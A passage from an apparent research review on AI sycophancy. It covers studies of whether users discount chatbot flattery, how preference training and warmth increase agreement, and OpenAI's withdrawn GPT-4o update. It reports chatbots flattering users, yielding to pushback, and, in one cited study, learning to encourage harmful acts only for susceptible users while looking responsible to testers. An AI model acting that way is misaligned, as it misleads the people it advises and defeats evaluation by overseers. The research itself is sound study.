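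In another part of their study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. A chatbot with one of four levels of sycophancy commented on their drafts at least twice before they submitted each email. Nobody saw a mark for the first email before starting the second. When an AI grader scored the final emails, their quality did not differ significantly between the four chatbots, so marks might not have shown people that flattery had done any harm.

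The publicly registered trial *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* may fill the gap. The plan is to recruit 800 American adults and vary both the AI's "agreement regime" and the "revelation timing" over a series of questions. "Revelation timing" may refer to when participants find out the right answer, but the details of the design are not public. Participants will apparently earn bonuses for accuracy and rate the AI's answers, and their ratings will affect what it tells them.

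The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in progress by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy.

### Which uses of AI give feedback

Until such results arrive, the best guide to where people will learn is where they find out that they were wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life can be late, as with financial or career advice, or muddled, as when a job application fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the advice. For personal and political questions it may never come at all. Common uses of chatbots can be sorted roughly on this basis:

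| Use | When the outcome arrives | How clearly it tests the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Seconds or minutes | Very clearly if the question is whether it runs, less so if it is whether the design is good |
| Facts and sums | As soon as the user checks | Very clearly |
| Forecasts | Days to years | The event is clear, but one event says little about a probability |
| Essays | Days or weeks | Fairly well, though marks also depend on the marker |
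| Business plans and job applications | Weeks to years | Poorly, because luck and competitors also matter |
| Diet, savings and careers | Months to decades | Poorly, because so much else changes in the meantime |
| Relationships | Often never | Hardly at all |

Programmers are in the best position to learn from feedback, but a failed test shows only that the code is wrong, not that the chatbot should have objected to the programmer's plan. Most of the students who repaired faulty programs with an agreeable chatbot noticed no difference between it and a franker one, even though they could see how accurate their programs were. Jones and colleagues' participants had an easier task, because their feedback followed a single piece of advice and immediately showed whether it was right.

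Forecasts take longer to learn from, even when the outcome is clear. Suppose a chatbot tells people that their projects have an 80% chance of success when the real figure is 50%. One project in five would fail even if the chatbot were right, and one in two actually fails, so a single failure is only 2.5 times as likely under the real figure. Someone who starts only one business won't see enough outcomes to judge the chatbot's forecasts, but an investor who asks about fifty businesses might.

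Essays fall in the middle. A student who hands in ten a year can compare the chatbot's praise with ten marks. If it called every essay outstanding and she got mostly Cs, she will probably learn to discount its praise. A novelist who finishes one book every three years has far fewer chances to make that comparison.

Relationship advice is hardest to learn from, partly because acting on flattery can prevent the outcome that would have shown the advice was wrong. If a chatbot tells a woman she is right not to call her sister, and she doesn't call, she never finds out how the conversation would have gone.

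A user may trust an AI advisor's opinion of her sister because it has been right about her spreadsheets. Jones and colleagues' experiments can't show how far trust carries over from one subject to another, because all their questions were similar.

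## Whether flattery wears off over weeks of use

Participants in Jones and colleagues' study had five short conversations with an advisor in a single sitting, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. Over that time, its compliments might lose their effect through habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition. For example, someone who moves next to a railway may stop noticing the trains after a few weeks.

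Users can get used to praise without finding out that it was wrong, so habituation could help those who never learn whether it was accurate. But enjoying praise less is different from discounting it, which means giving it less weight. A pianist whose chatbot tells her every day that she is ready for a competition may stop enjoying the praise but still enter because she believes it. Another pianist may enjoy the praise every morning while giving it no weight.

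### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The longest published experiment on sycophantic AI appears to be a three-week study that Ibrahim and colleagues ran in early 2026. Its 1,364 participants were American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those assigned an AI had four conversations a week with it, each of at least seven turns.

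Participants picked their topics from a list of 16, which the researchers had built around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. An AI that approves of everything could do real harm by encouraging such decisions.

All three AIs were the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the researchers added a second step that removed any validation from the neutral AI's replies. This gave them the comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked.

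After each conversation, participants rated how it went. Every week, they also said how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their AI and to the people close to them.

| What participants reported | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | Change over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | Higher | Rose with both, faster with the sycophantic AI |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
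| Feeling good afterwards | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
| Intention to act on the advice | Higher | Flat or slightly down |
| Certainty about their own view | No significant difference | Flat or slightly down |
| Inclination to ask the AI instead of friends and family | Higher | Appeared early and persisted |

The flattering AI kept its appeal. People felt more understood by it than by the neutral AI, and that gap grew over time.

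The effects were small, though. On a seven-point scale, the sycophantic AI reduced people's preference for friends and family over AI by 0.37 points more than the neutral AI did (d = 0.19). If you picked one person at random from each group, there would be about a 55% chance that the one who used the sycophantic AI was more drawn to asking AI, compared with 50% if flattery made no difference.

Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for what could explain this shift. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the three overlap. They also don't prove what caused the shift, since the researchers couldn't assign feelings at random. Greater certainty didn't explain the shift, which suggests that people were drawn to the AI by how it made them feel rather than by becoming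 surer that they were right.

People with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though they spent as much time with other people as before. Those with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, but the difference was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic AI. Ibrahim and colleagues think friends and family compared poorly with an AI that was always understanding.

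### What lasting appeal says about discounting

These results suggest that people don't tire of flattery after a dozen conversations. But they mostly concern people's opinion of the AI, and the study can't show whether the AI's influence on people faded.

The closest measure of influence was how certain people felt about their own view. Flattery hadn't clearly raised that certainty, so there was no clear effect to wear off. Each conversation also concerned a different dilemma, so someone who felt less certain in the third week might have picked a harder problem. Detecting discounting would have required measuring how much similar praise changed people's minds in the first week and again in the third.

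Some of the final measures are more encouraging. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI were no less intellectually humble than those who used the neutral AI (d = 0.01), and they didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person (d = 0.06). They may have discounted the flattery, or they may have believed it without letting it change their overall view of themselves. For example, a man can accept that he was right to refuse his cousin a loan without deciding that he is wiser than most people.

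Participants recognised what kind of AI they had, since their ratings of how validating and how challenging it had been matched the instructions the researchers had given it. But that doesn't mean they saw it as a flatterer. A good friend can be supportive too, so to recognise flattery, participants would have needed to realise that the AI would have supported them whatever they had done.

Nothing in the study helped them to find that out, and the researchers never showed anyone how a decision had turned out.

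### How far the three weeks resemble real use

Payment may have hidden some habituation. Participants earned a median of $12 an hour, and those who completed all 12 conversations received another $10, so someone tired of the compliments had a reason to continue that an unpaid user wouldn't have. About 84% of those with an AI completed every conversation. The dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that flattery made people more or less likely to stay.

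Other long experiments share these problems. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such studies put people on a schedule and can include only those willing to take part. People who know that researchers are keeping their conversations may also behave differently. For example, a participant might avoid asking about an affair she would have described to a chatbot at home.

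The AIs also kept no memory of past conversations, while many commercial chatbots now do. Memory could make flattery more convincing, because the chatbot could praise a user for standing up to the boss she complained about last month. It could also expose the flattery, if she noticed that the chatbot had praised both her decision to resign and her decision to stay.

So far, a chatbot's memory of the user seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. With all three, people came to feel closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Memory didn't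 reliably speed up any of these changes.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbots were, so they can't say whether memory strengthens flattery. But their participants' trust rose from day to day, although nobody told them whether the advice was good. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, evidence of mistakes lowered trust. Without such evidence, five days of pleasant conversation seem to be enough to raise trust a little further.

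Ibrahim and colleagues tested only one underlying model, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A newer model might flatter more subtly, so people could take longer to tire of the flattery.

### Why people choose the flatterer

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people described a personal situation and briefly discussed it with each of the three AIs, which were unlabeled and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with about a third expected by chance.

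People who chose the flattering AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging AI more often said that it was the most objective.

Consumer psychologists would predict this. People seem to have wanted to talk to the flattering advisor without thinking that it gave better advice. If so, telling them that its advice is no better won't put them off, because they didn't choose it for the quality of its advice.

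Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference, but they compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more flattering one, and their participants discussed decisions such as how to invest $1,000. Someone choosing an investment has less need to feel understood than someone who has just fallen out with her mother.

People also made this choice after only three turns with each AI, so it shows what they like at first. Ibrahim and colleagues could have learned more about whether flattery wears off by offering the same choice to people who had already used the sycophantic AI for three weeks.

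Flattery may also make people less interested in a second opinion, one of the few things that have helped people discount biased advice. In a further experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral AI and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). These are small effects on what people expected, and in the three-week study the flattered group didn't spend less time with others, though they may still have asked for fewer opinions during that time.

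### Liking it less and wanting it more

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from a study of friendliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

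In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. It narrowed partly because people grew tired of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation. But slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation.

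Participants thought the warm and cold versions were about equally helpful, and this didn't change over the month. They could apparently enjoy the warmth without thinking it made the AI more helpful.

However, participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended increased over the month, and increased faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the AI. People who had used the warm versions also rated their desire to seek AI companionship in future about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

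Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting, which psychologists have also observed in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The largest group, at 45%, came to both like and want the AI more.

If flattery works the same way as warmth, users could get bored of compliments long before they stop coming back for them. But a chatbot can be warm without flattering anyone. It can tell jokes and claim to have had a bad day while telling someone that her business plan is hopeless. Kirk and colleagues also didn't measure whether the warm versions changed people's opinions of themselves or their decisions.

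Kirk and colleagues also found that people came to feel less understood by the AI over four weeks, especially by the warm versions. This appears to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that people came to feel more understood over three weeks, especially by the sycophantic version. The studies used different models and asked slightly different questions. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were also assigned to discuss government policy, which gives an AI little opportunity to show understanding.

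The appeal of flattery may last longer than that of friendliness. A joke is less funny the second time, and a chatbot's claim that it loves rainy afternoons has nothing to do with the user, but a chatbot can approve of something new the user has done each day. Another possible explanation is that Kirk and colleagues' participants had 20 conversations. The sycophantic AI might have begun to lose its appeal after its twelfth, but nobody has run the experiment long enough to find out.

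### One conversation can be enough

Flattery can do harm even if it wears off within months. Someone who resigns because a chatbot praised her plan will gain little from growing tired of its praise months later.

People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) studied 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 60% of the comparison group. Even when the advice had serious consequences or was hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed it.

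Each participant had only one conversation, so the study can't show whether people follow advice less often as they get used to it. The figures may also be too high, because participants reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to seem cooperative. A figure as high as 60% for following a chatbot's suggestions about hobbies probably includes many things people were going to do anyway.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. The overall sycophancy of a conversation didn't predict whether people followed the advice. But when Luettgau and colleagues analyzed the components of sycophancy separately, they found that people followed advice more often if the chatbot had flattered them. They hadn't planned this analysis, and people who were already eager to change their lives may have attracted more praise. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is reassuring because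 a chatbot that only repeats what users think will rarely surprise them.

### Eight weeks of quiet disagreement

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without flattery in a longer experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

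Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The study's small effect is weak evidence that people adapt to persuasion when it continues for weeks. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention the policy, and most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. The small effect could mean that users learned to resist its arguments, or just that they rarely saw any. The study does show that a biased chatbot's influence doesn't necessarily build up with long use.

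A flattering chatbot can find something to praise in almost any essay, plan or quarrel, so it has far more opportunities than the covert chatbot, which had to wait for one particular subject. The flatterer also agrees with its user, whereas the covert chatbot had to argue against what its user already believed.

The open conversation is more relevant to the optimistic view. People in that group had been using an ordinary chatbot, and a persuasive one could still change their views a lot, so familiarity hadn't made them immune. It might have made them more resistant, but to test that, Velez and colleagues would have needed another group who had the same conversation without first using the ordinary chatbot.

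### Why heavy users are a poor guide

People choose how much to use chatbots, so those who have used them for years may differ from those who hardly use them in ways other than experience. Even if three weeks is too short to see flattery wear off, comparing these two groups wouldn't settle the question. For the same reason, Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't tell whether experience explained the baseline chatbot's larger effect on weekly AI users.

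Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to follow an AI's personal advice. Experience may make people more trusting, but the researchers point out that experienced users could instead be asking easier questions, getting better advice by wording their questions well, or starting with a more favourable attitude to AI.

Heavy users want different things from a chatbot than other users do. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before their experiment, heavy AI users were 11 times more likely than others to have sought companionship or emotional support from an AI in the past year. Some of them may have been lonely before they began using AI heavily. If they turn out to be more responsive to flattery than other users, loneliness could be the reason, and years of practice at discounting flattery might still have made them less responsive than they used to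 be.

People who learn the most may also stop using the chatbot, which would distort the comparison. Suppose 1,000 people regularly ask a chatbot for personal advice, and 300 of them notice that it flatters them and start to discount its praise. Of those 300, 200 are annoyed enough to quit. A researcher who compares the 800 remaining users with the 200 who left will find that only 100 of the remaining users, or 12.5%, discount the praise, while all of the former users do. It will look as though using the chatbot makes people gullible, even though it taught 300 people to be careful. Some of the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied had quit for this reason.

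The bias can also run in the other direction. Programmers use chatbots all day, and many knew how companies train these models before they asked one for personal advice. If most of the heavy users in a survey were programmers, researchers might find a lot of scepticism among them and wrongly attribute it to experience with chatbots.

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly assigning how much each person uses a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues came close to this when, alongside their month-long experiment, they ran a separate one in which 1,506 people had a single conversation and then waited a month. Both groups could then say goodbye to the AI, which took a little time. Of the people who had used it for a month, 44% did so, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it once. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two experiments, so this comparison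 could still reflect differences between the groups.

A safer test is to compare how heavy and light users respond to randomly assigned flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 391 people, who each had one conversation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt much more validated and recognized for their strengths (d = 0.73), and how often people used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings. In the three-week study, people who already trusted AI advice were affected about as much as those who didn't.

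That neither supports nor refutes the optimistic view. If half of the 391 people were heavy users, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in flattery's effect on heavy and light users. Flattery could therefore have had little more than half as much effect on heavy users as on light users, and the difference might well have gone undetected.

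## Whether AI models adapt to their users in turn

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, each AI had fixed instructions and no memory, so only the participants could change. Commercial chatbots change too. A chatbot can learn a good deal about its user within days, and every few months its company may replace the model with one trained partly on people's ratings. Over years, users' habits could change how much chatbots in general praise people. If models get better at flattery while people learn to discount it, people may end up no better protected.

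### What a chatbot does with what it knows about you

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this background. The conflicts came from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used, and in every case the forum had blamed the poster. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

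Each model answered with the student's conversations as background and, separately, with a memory profile that summarised the student based on those conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
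| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

In three of the models, the profile raised agreement far more than the conversations did, although it contained less information about the student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have mattered more than the information. Some of the other increases weren't a response to the user either, since unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student raised agreement by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

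The signs of adaptation were clearer in politics. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of government policies matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no reliable difference by itself. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale, than when it made no inference.

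Knowing about a user doesn't always make a model more agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with invented descriptions of users' backgrounds and personalities. The descriptions made the answers more emotionally validating. But the models challenged people's assumptions more often when giving personal advice, and they were no more likely to excuse people whom Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel. In debates, though, the descriptions made the models more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the descriptions, which may be why they didn't find the large increases that Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles.

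Neither study tested whether a chatbot adapts to a user who discounts its praise. A chatbot would have trouble detecting such a user, because someone who skips the compliment at the top of every reply may type the same messages as someone who values it. A chatbot can respond only to what users tell it, and many of those who object want more agreement.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Some pushed back by criticising its first assessment, and others by supplying a lot of one-sided detail. One person asked whether their texts were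 anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wavered once they objected to its answer.

People pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. That difference explains very little, because if the sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it applied to every subject, the extra pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. Claude may give in more easily when the subject is a relationship, or the problem may be that it has only one side of the story.

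These figures can't prove that pushback causes sycophancy, since people may push back more in conversations where Claude would have been agreeable anyway. If pushback does cause it, users can get the validation they want by arguing, and that validation deserves less weight than agreement they didn't have to argue for. For example, if Claude agrees that a woman's sister was unfair only after the woman objects three times, its agreement is weak evidence about the sister.

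### How training turns approval into flattery

People's ratings of a chatbot's answers can affect its next version, even if the chatbot retains nothing it learns in a conversation. Companies usually train a model first to predict text and then to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot will learn to agree, even if no one intended it.

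In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them, using comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people preferred an answer. The resulting reward model also favoured truthful answers, so answers that agreed with the user had an advantage but weren't always preferred.

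Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such an advantage. In an idealised version of the process, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward. Suppose a user believes something false, and before training the model agrees with her 20% of the time and corrects her 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, or 1.5 to 1. Assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model then agrees 27% of the time. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, and the model agrees 65% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction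 by the same margin, agreement would have fallen to 3% with β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with users or correcting them. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. The reward models scored agreement higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so training on ratings can encourage honesty as well as flattery.

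Training on preferences may not be the source of most flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, using three tests. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every comparison, the model that had only imitated example answers was already at least 92% as sycophantic as it was after preference training. For instance, one model scored 53% for social sycophancy after learning to predict text, 84% after imitating examples and 88% after training on preferences.

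Whether models adapt to their users seems to depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models. Even the versions trained only to predict text leaned towards an answer suggested by the question. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it, while every version with later training abandoned its answer more readily.

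The preferences are also less biased than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences in validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

Yang and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that raters are the main source of flattery. But they used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and didn't test training a chatbot on ratings from its own users. Such ratings could be more biased, because users would be judging answers about their own mistaken beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes models more sycophantic, but haven't tested it.

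### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known example of this kind of training is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

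Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the updated model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

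OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

This is the closest thing to an observed case of users' approval making a widely used chatbot more flattering. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and called its explanation an early assessment. But it is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot after a short conversation.

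The withdrawal is weaker evidence that users' resistance makes models more honest. OpenAI monitored user feedback that weekend, among other things, but doesn't say how much weight it gave that feedback. People at OpenAI decided to remove the model; disappointed users didn't retrain it to be less sycophantic by pressing the thumbs-down button. The company might have taken longer to notice a model that agreed just as often but was less effusive.

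### Flattering only the people who fall for it

If most users learn to dislike flattery and give it a thumbs-down, their ratings might protect everyone else, provided the chatbot treats all users alike.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest for responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still advising the rest responsibly.

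The chatbot could tell susceptible users from the others using information about their character, so it could get approval from both groups. A careful user who tested the chatbot would have seen it behave responsibly, and so would most researchers. When the susceptible users were 2% of the total, the trained models did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

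If real chatbots learned the same way, one person's scepticism would do little to help other users. But Williams and colleagues simulated users with other language models, and describe some of the simulated feedback as unrealistic. Jain and colleagues show that models can use information about people to shape their answers, but not that companies have trained them to single out gullible people.

### Warmth without ratings

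Companies can also make a model more sycophantic just by making it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers in a warmer style, intending to keep the content the same, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

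The researchers also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain why the warm models made more errors. Training on warm answers probably changed more than the models' tone, perhaps because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

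Nobody rated these models' answers during training. If users enjoy feeling understood and a company responds by making its chatbot warmer, the chatbot may start agreeing with them more, even if nobody rewarded it for agreeing. In the three-week study, feeling understood was the strongest statistical explanation of why people were drawn to the sycophantic AI, which gives companies a reason to make their chatbots warmer.

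### What developers have reduced

Companies can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people had pushed back against Claude. During training, Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic then tested its new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Claude Mythos Preview, also improved on other subjects.

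Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong is a hard test, because Claude tries to be consistent with what it has already written. But the comparison may still favour the new models, because Anthropic chose conversations in which older models had failed, and a newer model may have different weaknesses. Anthropic also says that many things change between versions, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

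In Jain and colleagues' tests, the students' conversations and memory profiles did not make OpenAI's GPT 5.1 more agreeable, which gives some further reason for optimism. But it still found no fault with the user in 41% of cases where Reddit users had. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models and found no clear industry-wide trend in either direction.

Anthropic's method differs importantly from the training that OpenAI blamed for its update because the user doesn't grade the answer. If a user is delighted to hear that her sister was unfair, the model gets no reward for her reaction.

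### Why employees agree with the boss

An economic model helps explain why the choice of grader matters. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm relies on subjective judgements of their work.

Suppose a boss guesses that a new shop will sell 100 coats a week, but the employee she pays to investigate does research that suggests 60. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains that if nobody will ever learn the true figure, she can reward him only by how close he comes to her own estimate. That makes some sense, because an employee who had done no work would probably be further off. But if he can guess her estimate, he does better to report 80 than 60.

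This can happen even if the boss isn't vain, because she is using her own opinion as evidence, much as people without feedback did when they judged Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them. Users often tell a chatbot what they think, so it doesn't have to infer their opinions.

Prendergast also showed that a firm may do better to give up performance pay, accepting less effort in return for more honest reports. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to stop training on users' ratings of answers they can't check. When a model writes a program, the company can train on test results, which are better than the user's opinion, but it can't test advice about a sister that way. Users have little chance of learning to discount flattery on subjects like that, and ratings are also most likely to reward it there.

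### When everyone adds two points

If users do learn to discount praise, an advisor might praise them more. Suppose an advisor marks essays out of 10 and adds two points to every score, so an essay that deserves a 5 gets a 7. If every user knows this and subtracts two, they all recover the correct score.

If only half of them subtract two, the other half believe the essay deserves a 7. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models advisors of this kind, who want listeners to form too favourable a belief but lose something by misreporting. These advisors inflate what they say, which deceives naive listeners. In a related model, from *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006), the possibility that a listener is naive leads to inflated language and biased decisions, but the advisor's messages also carry more precise information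 than they would if every listener were sceptical.

A simple calculation shows why subtraction doesn't stop the advisor from exaggerating. Suppose it gains 4 for each point by which it raises users' opinion of an essay, and loses a total of 1, 4 or 9 if it exaggerates by one, two or three points. The first point loses it 1 and the second another 3, both less than the 4 it gains, so both are worth adding. The third would lose it another 5, so the advisor stops at two.

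Now suppose that every user subtracts two points from the advisor's scores. An extra point of praise still raises their opinion by one point, so the advisor has the same reason to exaggerate. If it became honest, users would still subtract two and take a 5 for a 3. The advisor therefore has to keep inflating its scores even though it fools nobody. It will also keep inflating them if only half of its users are sceptical.

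Users can discourage flattery by giving praise less weight, but not by correcting the score by a fixed amount. If each point of praise moves their opinion by only half a point, the advisor gains 2 from each point instead of 4, and it will exaggerate by one point instead of two.

The inflation in the essay example is also unusually easy for users to correct, because the advisor adds the same amount to every score. Kartik (2009) found in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that inflated messages bunch at the top of the scale. If the advisor can't go above 10, essays that deserve 8, 9 and 10 all receive a 10, and a user who subtracts two will think each deserves an 8. The flatterer in the drafts example is worse still, because it praises nearly everything and users can't recover what it left out by subtracting.

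There is no direct evidence that AI companies have inflated their chatbots' praise because users had begun to discount it. The advisors in Cain's experiments exaggerated more after disclosing their bias, but they were people who could anticipate how others would react. A chatbot would normally have to learn to exaggerate more through training, and that would happen only if more praise still earned better ratings. Yu and Rau's participants trusted replies less once the flattery became obvious, which should lower the ratings those replies receive.

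### Whether punishing praise produces quieter flattery

More worryingly, if users give low ratings to obvious praise but still reward agreement, their ratings might train models to flatter through subtler agreement. The flattery would then become harder to discount just as people were getting better at noticing it.

Suppose that when a user is wrong, a model openly praises her idea, agrees in a neutral tone, or corrects her, each a third of the time. Suppose also that users have learned to dislike gushing, so training on their ratings changes the proportions to one-seventh open praise, four-sevenths neutral agreement, and two-sevenths correction.

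| Answer to a user who is wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Open praise | 33% | 14% |
| Quiet agreement | 33% | 57% |
| Correction | 33% | 29% |

The model now endorses the user's mistake 71% of the time, up from 67%, even though its open praise has fallen by more than half. The drop in compliments therefore does not show that the model has become more honest.

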